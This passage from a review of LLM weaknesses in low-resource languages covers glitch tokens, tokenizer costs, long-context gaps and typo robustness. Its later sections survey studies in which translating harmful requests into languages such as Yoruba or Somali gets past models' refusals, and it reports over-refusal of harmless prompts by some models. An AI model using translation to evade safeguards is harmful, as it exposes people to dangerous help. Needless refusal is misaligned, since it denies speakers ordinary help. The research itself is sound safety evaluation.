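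That origin suggests that such tokens arise because developers build the vocabulary from one sample of text and often train the model on another. A username common in the first sample gets its own token, but if the second sample leaves out the counting forum, that token rarely appears in training and its vector stays nearly meaningless. Researchers call these under-trained tokens, or glitch tokens.

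Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed a way to find under-trained tokens automatically. Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks a model's numbers slightly at every training step, including the vector that represents each token. Training on a token counteracts the shrinking, but the vector of a token that never appears keeps getting shorter. If each step shrinks it by one part in 100,000, less than 1% of its original length remains after 500,000 steps. A very short vector therefore suggests that a token is under-trained. Land and Bartolo tested the most suspicious 2% of tokens and confirmed one as under-trained if the model gave it a probability below 1% even when prompted to repeat it. On one open model, this found 175 of the 191 tokens identified by testing the whole vocabulary.

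Typically, 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary was severely under-trained. The results also support the explanation that under-trained tokens arise when a tokenizer and its model are trained on different data. GPT-J, which reused GPT-2's tokenizer but had different training data, had 200 confirmed under-trained tokens, compared with 49 and 67 in two GPT-2 models. GPT-NeoX, whose tokenizer and model were trained on the same data, had 10. A single file can create such a token. One long string in StarCoder2's vocabulary came from a document that repeated placeholder Latin to show how long a variable name can be.

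### Do current models still have them?

Newer vocabularies have their own under-trained tokens. Land and Bartolo found some in GPT-4o that apparently came from Chinese advertisements, including one for a lottery app. In January 2025, Willison linked to tests in which DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models mistook " Nameeee" for an emoji or a mathematical expression.

In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models, some of them from 2026, and classed between 11.9% and 19.5% of each vocabulary as glitch tokens. They counted any token that a model failed to repeat, spell out or measure in characters. A model receives numbers instead of letters, so it can fail to spell or measure ordinary tokens too, and the high percentages don't mean that the problem has grown. They counted 22,026 glitch tokens in Llama 3.1 8B, while Land and Bartolo's stricter test had confirmed 556 in Llama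 3 8B, whose vocabulary is the same size.

Some of these failures affect normal use. In one example, a user asks about "fortawesome", the name of an icon library, and the model describes a game about building forts. With a space between "fort" and "awesome", it describes the icon library. Tang and colleagues also tested five models on three practical tasks, using 2,000 sampled glitch tokens per model: answering a question about a name, copying text exactly and completing a name in code. The models failed at least one task for 70.7% of the tokens.

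A simple repair is to stop the tokenizer from forming the glitch token. This fixed about 40% of cases but broke other words. For example, one tokenizer builds "Infrastructure" by first forming the glitch token "rastructure", so removing that token also split "Infrastructure" into three pieces. Tang and colleagues instead left the tokenizer unchanged and, after tokenization, replaced each glitch token with other tokens that spell the same text. This fixed 85.1% of glitch tokens on average without affecting normal ones, and raised accuracy on the practical tasks from 45.2% to 67.8%. It also reduced unsafe answers to harmful requests containing glitch tokens.

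The evidence is thinner for the largest commercial models. Tang and colleagues cite user reports of glitches in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but such reports don't show how common the problem is. It is probably rare in ordinary conversation and more of a risk for software that handles product codes, usernames or database fields.

### Should a model guess or ask?

If a message is damaged but not hopeless, the model can guess what the user meant or ask. Asking about every typo would make it unbearable to use. Suppose p is the probability that its best guess is right. Asking is the better choice when

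(1 − p) × cost of a wrong guess > cost of asking

Suppose a clarifying question takes up half a minute of the user's time and the model is 90% sure of its guess. If a wrong guess wastes one minute, guessing wastes 0.1 minutes on average, so the model should guess. If the guess is that the user wants to cancel a flight, and undoing a mistaken cancellation takes two hours, guessing wastes 12 minutes on average, so the model should ask. It should still ask if it is 99% sure, because guessing would then waste 1.2 minutes on average.

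The weak point of this rule is p, since a model can be confident and wrong about what a garbled word meant. Stating the guess, as in "I'm assuming you mean seat 14C", lets the user correct it. That works for answers but not for actions that take effect immediately. It is also too risky for a message such as "My son still has a fever, can I give him another", where the missing word could be any of several medicines.

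Asking the user to clarify is also often the best response when a damaged message might be harmful. It avoids both giving dangerous help and refusing someone who meant something innocent. The model should say that it couldn't read the message, because a bare "I can't help with that" sounds like a refusal, and an LLM judge may count it as one.

Many models work inside software that accepts only a fixed format, so they can't ask for clarification. Unless the format includes an option for unreadable input, the model has to guess. The "abstain" option in IndicJR could serve this purpose. The recorded abstention rate was 5% for GPT-4o and 85% for Sarvam 1, a model built for Indian languages. But Pattnayak and Chowdhuri also recorded an abstention whenever a model's JSON was broken, and less than a fifth of Sarvam 1's replies were valid, so most of its abstentions were probably formatting errors.

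## Why do models work worse in some languages?

A short, correctly typed question in Yoruba can still get a worse answer than the same question in English, mainly because models learn from far less Yoruba text. Tokenizers, poor transfer of knowledge learned in English, and a shortage of feedback from speakers probably contribute too, though their separate effects are harder to measure. The best models of late 2026 have nearly closed the gap on multiple-choice questions, at least in the languages for which developers publish scores. The gap is still large in the languages with the least training text.

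### How much text each language has

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) compared 30 languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. English makes up 41% of the pages and German 6%. Tagalog has about 80 million speakers but only 0.01% of the pages, because much of the Philippine web is in English. Fijian has 0.0001%, or one page in a million.

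Fifty-three models also translated English sentences into each of the other 29 languages and back. Scores for how much of the meaning survived, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.88 for German and 0.29 for Fijian. Across all the languages, the correlation between this score and the logarithm of a language's share was 0.86.

Because the relationship is logarithmic, scores tend to rise by a similar amount with each tenfold increase in text. German's share of the text is about 60,000 times Fijian's, or nearly five tenfold increases, so the difference of 0.59 between their scores is about 0.12 per increase. A thousand extra pages would therefore probably help Fijian far more than German.

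The amount of web text explains only part of the difference. Maltese scored about 0.74 although it made up only 0.003% of the pages. Burkert and colleagues suggest that carefully translated texts and institutional support, which Maltese has as an official language of the European Union, made up for the shortage. The page shares are also rough, because the program that identifies languages probably misses some pages in non-Latin scripts.

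### What the tokenizer adds

UTF-8 stores an unaccented Latin letter in one byte, a Greek letter in two, and a letter of Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, in three. The table shows the number of characters and bytes in one short sentence.

| Language | Sentence | Characters | Bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Water is life | 13 | 13 |
| Greek | Το νερό είναι ζωή | 17 | 31 |
| Hindi | जल ही जीवन है | 13 | 33 |

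ByT5, which works byte by byte, uses 13 tokens for the English sentence, 31 for the Greek and 33 for the Hindi. Tokenizers that merge frequent sequences use fewer, but mainly for languages that were common in the sample used to build their vocabulary. If that sample was mostly English, the English sentence may shrink to three tokens, one per word, while the Hindi one stays in many small pieces, so the difference can be larger than one would expect from the byte counts.

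Burkert and colleagues compared how commercial services tokenize different languages by sending 100 sentences in each language and dividing the number of characters by the number of tokens the service counted. Close European languages took about 1.1 times as many tokens per character as English. With Google's tokenizer, Khmer took 2.2 times as many and Tigrinya, a language of Ethiopia and Eritrea, took 3.4 times as many. With the Mistral and NVIDIA tokenizers, the same two languages took 10 to 13 times as many. Comparisons between scripts can mislead because one Chinese character carries more meaning than one Latin letter, but comparing two tokenizers on the same text avoids this problem. At the same price per token, the same Khmer text can cost about six times as much with one provider's tokenizer as with another's.

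One of the Tamil documents in *One ruler to measure them all* (Kim, Russell and colleagues, 2025) came to 42,124 tokens with Google's Gemini tokenizer and 103,990 with the tokenizer for Qwen, a family of open models from Alibaba. At $1 per million tokens, reading it once would cost about 4 cents with the first and 10 cents with the second. A context window of 128,000 tokens would hold three copies of the document with Gemini's tokenizer but only one with Qwen's.

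It is less clear how much the extra tokens lower answer quality. A model may recognise a word less reliably when it is split into six pieces, much as it does when a word is misspelt. But the languages that tokenizers split most also tend to have the least training text, so comparing languages can't easily separate the two causes.

### Knowledge learned in English

A model can answer a question correctly in English and still get it wrong in another language. In 2024, OpenAI published results on a translated version of ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test of school science on which guessing would score about 25%. GPT-4 answered 89.7% of the questions correctly in English but only 31.7% in Yoruba. It had evidently learned most of the science but could hardly use it in Yoruba.

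GPT-4o, a later model, scored 94.8% in English and 65.8% in Yoruba. The English score rose by only 5 points while the Yoruba score more than doubled, so most of the Yoruba gain must have come from handling the language better rather than from learning more science. Scores also varied widely among African languages. GPT-4 scored 83.5% in Swahili and 27.4% in Amharic.

Models probably work worse in some languages because most facts in their training data appear in English. To use those facts in Yoruba, a model has to learn to turn a Yoruba question into internal vectors similar to those for the English version, and with little Yoruba text it learns this poorly. The test scores can't show whether a model misread the question or understood it but failed to find the answer.

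One workaround is to translate the question into English, have the model answer in English, and translate the answer back. This helps only if the two translations lose less accuracy than working in the original language would. Models also translate badly to and from languages such as Fijian.

Training on English text also helps less with knowledge that English texts rarely cover. Tests translated from English mostly miss this weakness because they cover the same topics as the originals. Anthropic therefore also tests its models on INCLUDE, whose questions come from regional academic and professional exams in 44 languages, and on MILU, which tests cultural knowledge in ten Indian languages and English.

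### Too few people to give feedback

After pre-training, developers need people who can write good replies in a language and recognize bad ones. Burkert and colleagues estimate that only 10 of their 30 languages get dedicated training and testing at this stage from every major developer. The ten include Korean and Arabic but not Czech, which has a larger share of the web, so developers' choices matter as well as the amount of text. Some developers leave languages out of their data that others invest in.

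Feedback in a language could teach a model to follow instructions, ask sensible questions and recognize when to refuse in that language. The evidence that a shortage of feedback lowers ability is indirect, because languages that lack feedback mostly lack web text too, and developers rarely publish how much feedback they collected in each language.

### How large are the gaps now?

Global-MMLU is a version of the general-knowledge test MMLU in 42 languages. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* lists results for its newest models in 15 of them, as a percentage of each model's English score. The table shows six of these languages.

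| Model | Spanish | Chinese | Hindi | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 98.5 |
| Opus 5.5 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 98.6 | 98.3 | 96.3 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 97.2 | 96.9 | 93.6 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 98.1 | 97.7 | 96.6 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 87.0 |

Fable 5.2 does almost as well in Yoruba as in English. Haiku 5.5, the smallest of the four models, gets only 87% of its English score in Yoruba. If it scored 90% in English, it would score about 78% in Yoruba, so its share of wrong answers would more than double, from 10% to 22%.

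Progress has been fast. In the October 2025 version of Anthropic's page, Yoruba scores ranged from 46.1% to 78.9% of the English scores, and the best in a June 2026 version was 80.3%. Those figures come from a different translation of MMLU, so the change of test may explain part of the rise. A faulty translation can also lower a score when the model is not at fault.

These results are close to a best case. All four models ran at their highest reasoning setting, and multiple-choice questions don't require writing any Yoruba. The published table leaves out Igbo and Chichewa, which Anthropic notes are in the full test, and it doesn't include Fijian either.

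M-GATE is more demanding and covers lower-resource languages. The model translates an English sentence into another language, then translates the result back in a separate request that doesn't include the original. Three small language models from different companies compare the two English versions and score how much of the original meaning remains. On a sample of 300 pairs, their average scores correlated at 0.78 with those of three professional linguists, and agreement was no weaker for low-resource languages.

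Burkert and colleagues tested the models between March and July 2026 and based their main results on the 50 hardest sentences. GPT-5.5 had the highest average score, 0.82 across all 29 languages. For the ten lowest-resource languages, the average score rose from 0.33 for the earliest models, released in 2024, to 0.51 for recent ones, and the best recent models reached about 0.74. Scores for high-resource languages rose only from 0.82 to 0.85, partly because they had less room to improve. Letting a model reason before translating raised its score in all 27 comparisons, by 0.05 on average.

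Translations most often lost implications and who did what. For example, "she dismissed his concerns" could come back as "the concerns were dismissed". A reader might not notice the change because the sentence is fluent and nearly right. A low score doesn't show whether the model failed at writing the other language or reading it, and opposite mistakes can occasionally cancel out.

M-GATE also tests whether models can spot grammatical errors. Professional linguists wrote sentences that test rules English lacks, such as the Finnish case ending for going to Thailand. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged about 68% of the sentences correctly, where guessing would score 50%, and most models were near chance. The researchers deliberately kept sentences that fooled earlier models, and models did much better on ordinary ones. The scores can't be compared between languages because each language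 has its own sentences, but they show that a model can write a language fluently and still miss errors in it. This matters to anyone who uses a model for proofreading.

### Long documents in other languages

Models lose more accuracy on long inputs when the language is low-resource. Kim and colleagues showed this in 2025 with ONERULER, a version of the RULER benchmark in 26 languages. They hid sentences such as "The special magic number for 'apple' is: 7888231" in a book in each language and asked six models for the number: Gemini 1.5 Flash, o3-mini and four open models. On the simplest task, the accuracy gap between the five languages with the largest Wikipedias and the five with the smallest grew from 11 points at 8,000 tokens to 34 points at 128,000.

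If longer inputs had lowered scores by the same amount in every language, the gap would have stayed at 11 points. The other 23 points come from the combination of length and language, which separate tests of each would miss. Some languages need more tokens for the same text, but that can't explain the effect, because the inputs had the same number of tokens in every language. In ordinary use, where people send whole documents, the extra tokens would also make the input longer. Kim and colleagues suspect that developers use little text in low-resource languages when they train models to handle long inputs.

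At 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, Polish ranked first with 88%, English sixth with 83.9% and Chinese fourth from last with 62.1%. These scores don't show that models read Polish better than English, because each language had a different book, which may explain some of the differences. The instructions also allowed the answer "none", which o3-mini often gave when the number was there. Its accuracy at 128,000 tokens was 67% in English and 92% in Polish. The widening gap between groups of languages is stronger evidence than the rank of any one language.

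The models of the time also did better with English instructions, even when the document was in Korean. With Korean books of 128,000 tokens, average accuracy was 61% with Korean instructions and 78% with English ones. With English books of 64,000 tokens, switching the instructions from English to Korean lowered accuracy from 91% to 71%. Kim and colleagues tested this only with English, Korean and Polish, none of which is low-resource by their definition.

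*MGAL* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used United Nations reports, which exist in matching versions in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish, to avoid the problem of testing each language on different books. It tested 12 models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on reports of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Large open models matched the closed commercial ones in the higher-resource languages, but the commercial models did clearly better in the lower-resource ones, especially compared with small open models.

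The task also made a large difference. The models averaged about 73% accuracy on short-answer questions and 21% when choosing which sentence was missing from a passage. When they wrote a missing paragraph, it often read smoothly but included claims that the report didn't support.

MGAL provides little evidence about languages with very little text online, because even Arabic, the least common of its six languages on the web, has several thousand times Fijian's share. Its inputs averaged only about 24,000 to 34,000 tokens, depending on the task, so the results mostly apply to documents well below the upper limit.

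### Typos in other languages

Keyboards differ between languages, and so do common typos. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote a program that makes typos based on each language's keyboard layout, for example by replacing a letter with its neighbour. Speakers found these typos more natural than random ones in every language tested except Arabic. The program did not change numbers, so a typo couldn't alter the correct answer to an arithmetic problem.

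The study covered 18 open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters in 12 languages. Typos hurt reasoning more than classification. With one typo for every ten words, the Qwen models judged whether one sentence follows from another almost as well as they did without typos, but their score on a reading test fell from just over 50% to about 45%. On school mathematics, their score fell from about 40% to 27% with seven typos for every ten words, though few people make typos that often.

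The test formats may explain part of the contrast. A model that guesses at random among three labels is right a third of the time, whereas a wrong step in a calculation usually leads to a wrong number.

Models were generally more robust to typos in high-resource languages than in low-resource ones. Typos in the source text also harmed translation from English less than translation into English, so the models coped better with damaged English than with damaged text in other languages. Typos did less harm in English than in the other languages in TokSuite as well. Both studies used fairly small models, and the difference may be smaller in the largest models of 2026.

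### Mixed and romanised text

Many people switch languages within a sentence or write their own language in Latin letters. The Hindi sentence above becomes "jal hi jeevan hai", which takes 17 bytes instead of 33. It may therefore need fewer tokens, but that doesn't make it easier to understand. Romanised spelling varies, so the word for "life" may appear as "jeevan" or "jivan", and a model that learned the Devanagari form has to connect it to each spelling.

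Anthropic advises developers to submit text in its native script instead of a transliteration "for optimal results". This suggests that its models do worse on romanised text, but Anthropic gives no scores to show how much worse. For text that mixes languages, the closest available measurement is ONERULER's test of Korean documents with English instructions. But each part of that test was entirely in one language, which is easier to follow than a sentence that changes language halfway through.

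A long, typo-filled chat in romanised Yoruba would combine all of these difficulties. Models presumably do worse on such input than on input with only one of the difficulties, but there seems to be no published test of this. Adding up the separate losses would give a poor estimate of the total, since ONERULER found that longer inputs reduce performance more in some languages than in others.

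## Are models less safe in low-resource languages?

Poor knowledge of a language can affect a model's refusals as well as its answers. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of 50 studies, reports that most find weaker safety in low-resource languages than in English. But a model that fails to refuse may produce nonsense instead of dangerous help, and some models have given harmful answers most often in English.

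*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) found that translating harmful requests into low-resource languages got GPT-4 to help with 79% of them. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that models were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

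### Ten models in 79 languages

A much broader study, *Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, October 2026), tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. Some models give harmful answers in English too, so Migone looked only at requests that a model had answered safely in English. On average, between 21.9% and 44.4% of these got an unsafe answer in translation.

As with typos, part of that change could be random variation between runs. Asking every English question twice would show how much. The measure also counts only requests that go from safe in English to unsafe in translation, not the reverse, so it can't detect a model that is safer outside English.

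Nine of the ten models changed rank when Migone computed the rate in three ways, all meant to estimate the same thing from the same replies. Such a rate can also hide which model gives more unsafe answers. In an invented example, model A answers 90 of 100 requests safely in English, and 27 of those answers become unsafe in translation, a rate of 30%. Model B answers 50 safely in English, and 14 of those become unsafe, a rate of 28%. B looks slightly better by this measure, but if the requests answered unsafely in English are also answered unsafely in the other language, B gives 64 unsafe answers in that language and A gives 37.

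Unsafe answers clustered in certain language families, mostly the same ones for every model. Degenerate translations, in which the translation software produces broken text, follow a similar pattern, so the apparent risk of a language family may come partly from bad translations. Bad translations can't explain the whole pattern, because it also differed between models, and some of those differences remained after all of Migone's checks.

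Migone is vice-president of research at Welo Data, which sells multilingual training data, according to a company press release (Welo Data, 2026). The company had published results from what appears to be the same study ten months earlier, in *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), so the models date from 2025 or before. Commercial software translated the prompts, and an automatic grader scored more than 210,000 replies, about 270 per model in each language.

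The odds of an unsafe answer were 60% to 90% higher in Niger-Congo languages (which include Yoruba) and Nilo-Saharan languages than in low-resource Indo-European languages. If the rate in the Indo-European languages were 20%, it would be about 29% to 32% in the other two families. The earlier account presents these differences as a finding about the models, without the caveat about degenerate translations.

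### Separating the model, the language and the prompt

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), Zhang, Patel and colleagues at Stanford aimed to separate the causes that a single unsafe-response rate combines. They used MultiJail, Deng and colleagues' set of 315 prompts in ten languages: English, Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese.

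They sent each of the 3,150 versions ten times to 61 configurations, which gave about 1.9 million replies. Each configuration was one of 16 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families, with particular settings for how randomly it picks tokens. GPT-5.2 graded each reply from 1 (unsafe) to 5 (a safe refusal), and a 4 or 5 counted as safe. Its verdicts matched those of human graders for 93% to 97% of a sample.

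The analysis uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that separates a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Here the "pupil" is a configuration, and a safe reply counts as a correct answer:

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, and larger numbers come closer and closer to 100%. The other symbols have these meanings:

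- θ is the configuration's general ability to reply safely.
- δ is how much better or worse the configuration does in this language than its θ would suggest.
- β is how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English.
- γ is how much harder this language makes prompts in general.
- τ is the extra difficulty of this particular prompt in this language.
- α is how sharply the prompt separates safer configurations from less safe ones.

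English is the reference language, so δ, γ and τ are all zero there.

For a configuration with θ = 2 and a prompt with α = 1, with all other parameters at zero, the chance of a safe reply in English is σ(2), or 88%. In a language with γ = 0.5, it falls to σ(1.5), or 82%. If the prompt also has a τ of 1.5 in that language, it falls to σ(0), or 50%. Most of the drop in this example comes from the combination of prompt and language, which a general comparison of the two languages would miss.

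We can't tell from the replies alone how much difficulty belongs to γ and how much to τ, because adding 0.3 to a language's γ and subtracting 0.3 from each of its τ values would leave every prediction the same. Zhang and colleagues therefore picked 40 prompts that behaved similarly across languages and held their τ values close to zero. For the remaining 275, they assumed most τ values were small unless there was strong evidence otherwise.

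By the study's threshold for τ, 44% of the 275 prompts were unusually hard in Javanese and 34% in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. Prompts about theft and weapons were more likely to have a high τ than prompts about discrimination. In low-resource languages, the ten replies to one prompt were also more often a mix of safe and unsafe, so a test that collects only one reply per prompt is less reliable there.

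Yet language alone barely predicted whether a reply would be safe. Given one safe and one unsafe reply, predicting from each language's average alone identified the safe one 53.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The full formula did so 94.0% of the time. At least for these commercial models and ten languages, the choice of model and prompt mattered far more than the language.

### Why were some models least safe in English?

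The unsafe-response rate was highest in English for 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. Since most models appear in four configurations, the 22 represent only a handful of models, mostly versions of Grok. Across the Grok configurations, 22.0% of English replies were unsafe, compared with 12.3% of Bengali ones. With reasoning turned off, the figures were 35.4% and 18.8%.

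The Grok configurations without reasoning had an average θ of −0.36, compared with 0.92 across all configurations, and their δ was mostly positive outside English. This means they were poor at refusing in English and slightly better in other languages.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok seemed safer in Bengali only because it misunderstood the prompts and the judge counted its useless replies as safe. Another model looked for signs of incomprehension in Grok's replies and found them in only 2.2% of cases. Correcting for these changed the unsafe-response rate by less than 1%, and English stayed 6 to 9 points above every low-resource language. The researchers also read 300 prompts and replies from the configurations that were least safe in English. Typically, the English reply gave detailed help and the low-resource reply was a short refusal.

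Zhang and colleagues don't know what causes the reversal. Developers may have struck different balances between helpfulness and safety. Alternatively, prompts written in English may work best in English. Zhang and colleagues consider this unlikely because 22 of 53 configurations showed the same reversal on XSafety, a set that other researchers had translated with Google Translate.

But eight GPT configurations had joined the group of 22 and eight Grok configurations had left it, so the reversal must depend partly on the prompts. Because both prompt sets are largely translations, the second can't fully rule out an advantage for the original wording.

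Translation quality played only a small part in the gaps between languages. Native speakers rated 945 of MultiJail's Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations and found noticeable problems in 106 (11%). Automatic quality scores had a correlation of about −0.10 with τ, so they explained only about 1% of its variation.

Bad translations did affect the results where they occurred. The average τ was 0.58 for the worst translations and 0.13 for good ones. For the configuration in the example above, that is the difference between an 80% and an 87% chance of a safe reply. The most extreme cases included six severe mistranslations, one of which turned hot-wiring a car into warming it up. Native speakers also looked at 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme τ values and found a cultural mismatch in 12, such as a reference to an American institution.

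Another weakness of MultiJail is that it gives a model the same credit for refusing a harmless prompt as for refusing a dangerous one. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 prompts as harmless or mostly harmless.

### Tests that native speakers checked

Small open models are much worse at low-resource languages than the commercial models in the Stanford study, and many of their failures come from not understanding the language. In *SomaliBench Eval*, Dahir (2026) sent four small open models 100 harmful requests in English and in Somali. Dahir, a native Somali speaker, checked all the translations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted nearly all the replies into refusals, compliance (substantive help with the request) and unclear replies, which were incoherent, off topic or in the wrong language. The table gives the number of replies out of 100.

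| Model | Refused in English | Refused in Somali | Complied in Somali | Unclear in Somali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96 | 25 | 4 | 71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 7 | 12 | 81 |
| Aya-23-8B | 83 | 5 | 4 | 91 |

All four models refused far less often in Somali than in English, mostly because they gave unclear replies instead. Aya complied with 17 harmful requests in English and only 4 in Somali, so its unsafe-response rate made it look safer in Somali. But this is little evidence that Aya could tell harmful requests from harmless ones. When Dahir tried 50 harmless Somali prompts, Aya refused 34% of them and gave a helpful reply to 2%. Qwen never stayed on topic, and Llama did so in 6% of cases.

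Gemma had the best Somali of the four models, staying on topic for 62% of the harmless prompts. It refused more harmful requests than the others, but it was also the most dangerous when it didn't refuse. Only nine of the 30 Somali replies counted as compliance were coherent passages mainly in Somali, and all nine came from Gemma. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but it makes sense that a model must be fairly competent in a language before it can either refuse properly or do much harm in it.

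*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) found similar results for Yoruba. It tested six models with 400 prompts in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, and people labelled the replies for harm, helpfulness and comprehension. Refusal rates were as high as 69% in English and as low as 0% in Yoruba, mainly because the models didn't understand the Yoruba requests. In Pidgin, the most common harm to get past the models' safeguards was cultural stereotyping.

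*TukaBench* (2026) counts off-target replies separately, as deflections. Switching from English to African languages mostly raised the deflection rate. The unsafe-response rate rose for some models and stayed level or fell for others. Swahili, which has the most text of the languages in the set, gave the most stable results.

*LSR* (2026) reports a refusal rate of about 90% in English and roughly half in the West African languages it covers. It uses only 14 prompts, so each one changes the refusal rate by about 7 percentage points. A test this small can reveal a large drop but can't measure it precisely.

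Most of these tests use prompts translated from English, which people in Ghana or Ethiopia might never write. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues built a dataset called LoDNA to find out whether this matters (*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, 2026). It contains harmful questions in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, each in two versions. One is a literal translation that native speakers corrected, and the other they rewrote to fit local culture and idiom.

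Oppong and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They considered LLM judges unreliable in these languages, so they measured how likely the models were to produce a standard refusal phrase, such as "I'm sorry" or its Swahili equivalent. The average probability was almost the same for the literal prompts (1.05%) and the adapted ones (1.15%).

Oppong and colleagues conclude from these figures that the models fail to start a refusal in over 98.8% of cases. That conclusion is too strong, because a model can refuse without using a standard phrase, and a repetitive or garbled reply is unlikely to contain one. The figures do not mean that 99% of responses were unsafe, and without a matching figure for English prompts, it is hard to judge how low 1% is.

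Native speakers who read the replies found a lot of repetition, copied prompts and corrupted Amharic script. But they also found a fluent, grammatical Swahili reply in which a Mistral model complied with a harmful request, and incomprehension can't explain that failure. One model, AfriqueQwen, often followed harmful instructions in English as well, so it had little safe behaviour to carry over into other languages.

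### Why do the studies disagree?

Much of the disagreement comes from what researchers count. For example, Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate in SomaliBench was 93 points lower in Somali than in English. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026), the same model refused 97.5% of unsafe prompts in English, 80.6% in Bengali and 69.5% in Turkish.

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) counted unsafe answers instead. The same model gave none to 75 English prompts and 35 to 375 prompts in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. That rate of 9.3% is close to its 12% compliance rate in Somali. So the studies agree fairly well that this model gives harmful answers more often outside English, but the increase of around 10 percentage points is far smaller than the drop in its refusal rate from English to Somali.

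Garbled replies distort both measures, because a refusal rate counts them as failures and an unsafe-response rate counts them as successes. For example, Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break* reports that Tiny Aya Global, one of the company's own small models, refused 66% of harmful prompts that mixed languages and gave confused replies to about 30%. A test with only two labels, safe and unsafe, would have counted both kinds of reply as safe and scored the model as 96% safe.

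If unclear replies are left out, Gemma and Qwen were equally safe in Somali, since each refused in 86% of its intelligible replies. But Qwen gave only 29 such replies, so its figure is much less certain.

Model families also differ in how they fail. In the study that found Llama's drop in Turkish, Qwen2.5-7B refused unsafe prompts about as often in every language, but it needlessly refused 6.4% of safe prompts in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other 11 languages. A single safety score would hide this difference, and people who use those languages would get less help with ordinary questions. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports a similar contrast between larger open models, with Olmo-32B far less safe outside English and Llama-70B often safer.

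A model that is often unsafe in English has less room to get worse in other languages. In the company's account of the 79-language study, models with strong English safety had unsafe-response rates 20 to 25 points higher in low-resource languages, while the difference was less than 6 points for models that were often unsafe in every language. A small gap can therefore mean that a model is often unsafe in all languages, so comparing models requires the rates themselves as well as the gap.

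The source of the prompts also matters, though not consistently. In TukaBench, culturally grounded prompts caused more unsafe answers and more deflections than direct translations did, but in LoDNA they made little difference. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, an account of a multilingual testing exercise, recommends rewriting prompts for each language where possible. Its 2026 report notes that even an English name left in a translated prompt turns it into mixed-language text, which can make the test less effective.

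*IndicSafe* (2026) applied the cultural approach to ten models in 12 South Asian languages and labelled 18.7% of the replies unsafe. The unsafe rate was 49.5% for a Qwen model and 20.7% for GPT-4o. Grok-3 had the largest share of safe replies, at 84%, although later Grok models had the worst results in the Stanford study. The two studies used different prompts, languages and versions of Grok, so neither result can be generalised to all Grok models.

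Newer models are often safer, but not always. TukaBench found clear improvements between generations of the same model family. In the Stanford study, however, Claude 3 Haiku gave unsafe replies in 2.3% of cases and the newer Claude Haiku 4.5 in 4.4%, with the same sampling settings. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* attributes part of the difference between its 9.3% and GPT-4's 79% in 2023 to two more years of multilingual safety training. This may be right, but the two figures come from different models and prompts, so we can't tell from them how much the training helped.

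### What about current frontier models?

The most recent comparison of large commercial models is encouraging. *AIR-BENCH Live* (July 2026) gave 14 models 670 prompts in each of four languages, including English, and scored their safety from 0 to 1. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 1.00 in English and across all four languages.

Most of the other models did slightly worse across the four languages than in English alone. The published averages understate the gap because they include the English prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 overall, so it averaged about 0.49 in the other three languages. DeepSeek V3.2 and DeepSeek R1 were slightly safer outside English, which fits the Stanford results for that family. Grok 4.3 scored 0.72 on both measures, so the large reversal in earlier Grok models doesn't appear here.

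GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored perfectly on this set of prompts, but it covered only three languages besides English, too few to show how the models would do in Somali or Twi. Both models also have successors now. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, still treats the problem as open. It warns that safety training can degrade in lower-resource languages and in mixed-language prompts, and that attackers can exploit this.

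Many of the small models in these studies did little harm in Somali or Yoruba because they could hardly write a useful answer. That protection is disappearing in frontier models. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, does almost as well on Yoruba multiple-choice questions as on English ones. If such a model fails to refuse a harmful request in Yoruba, it is much more likely than the small models to give a usable answer.

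## Why do refusals fail in low-resource languages, and what repairs them?

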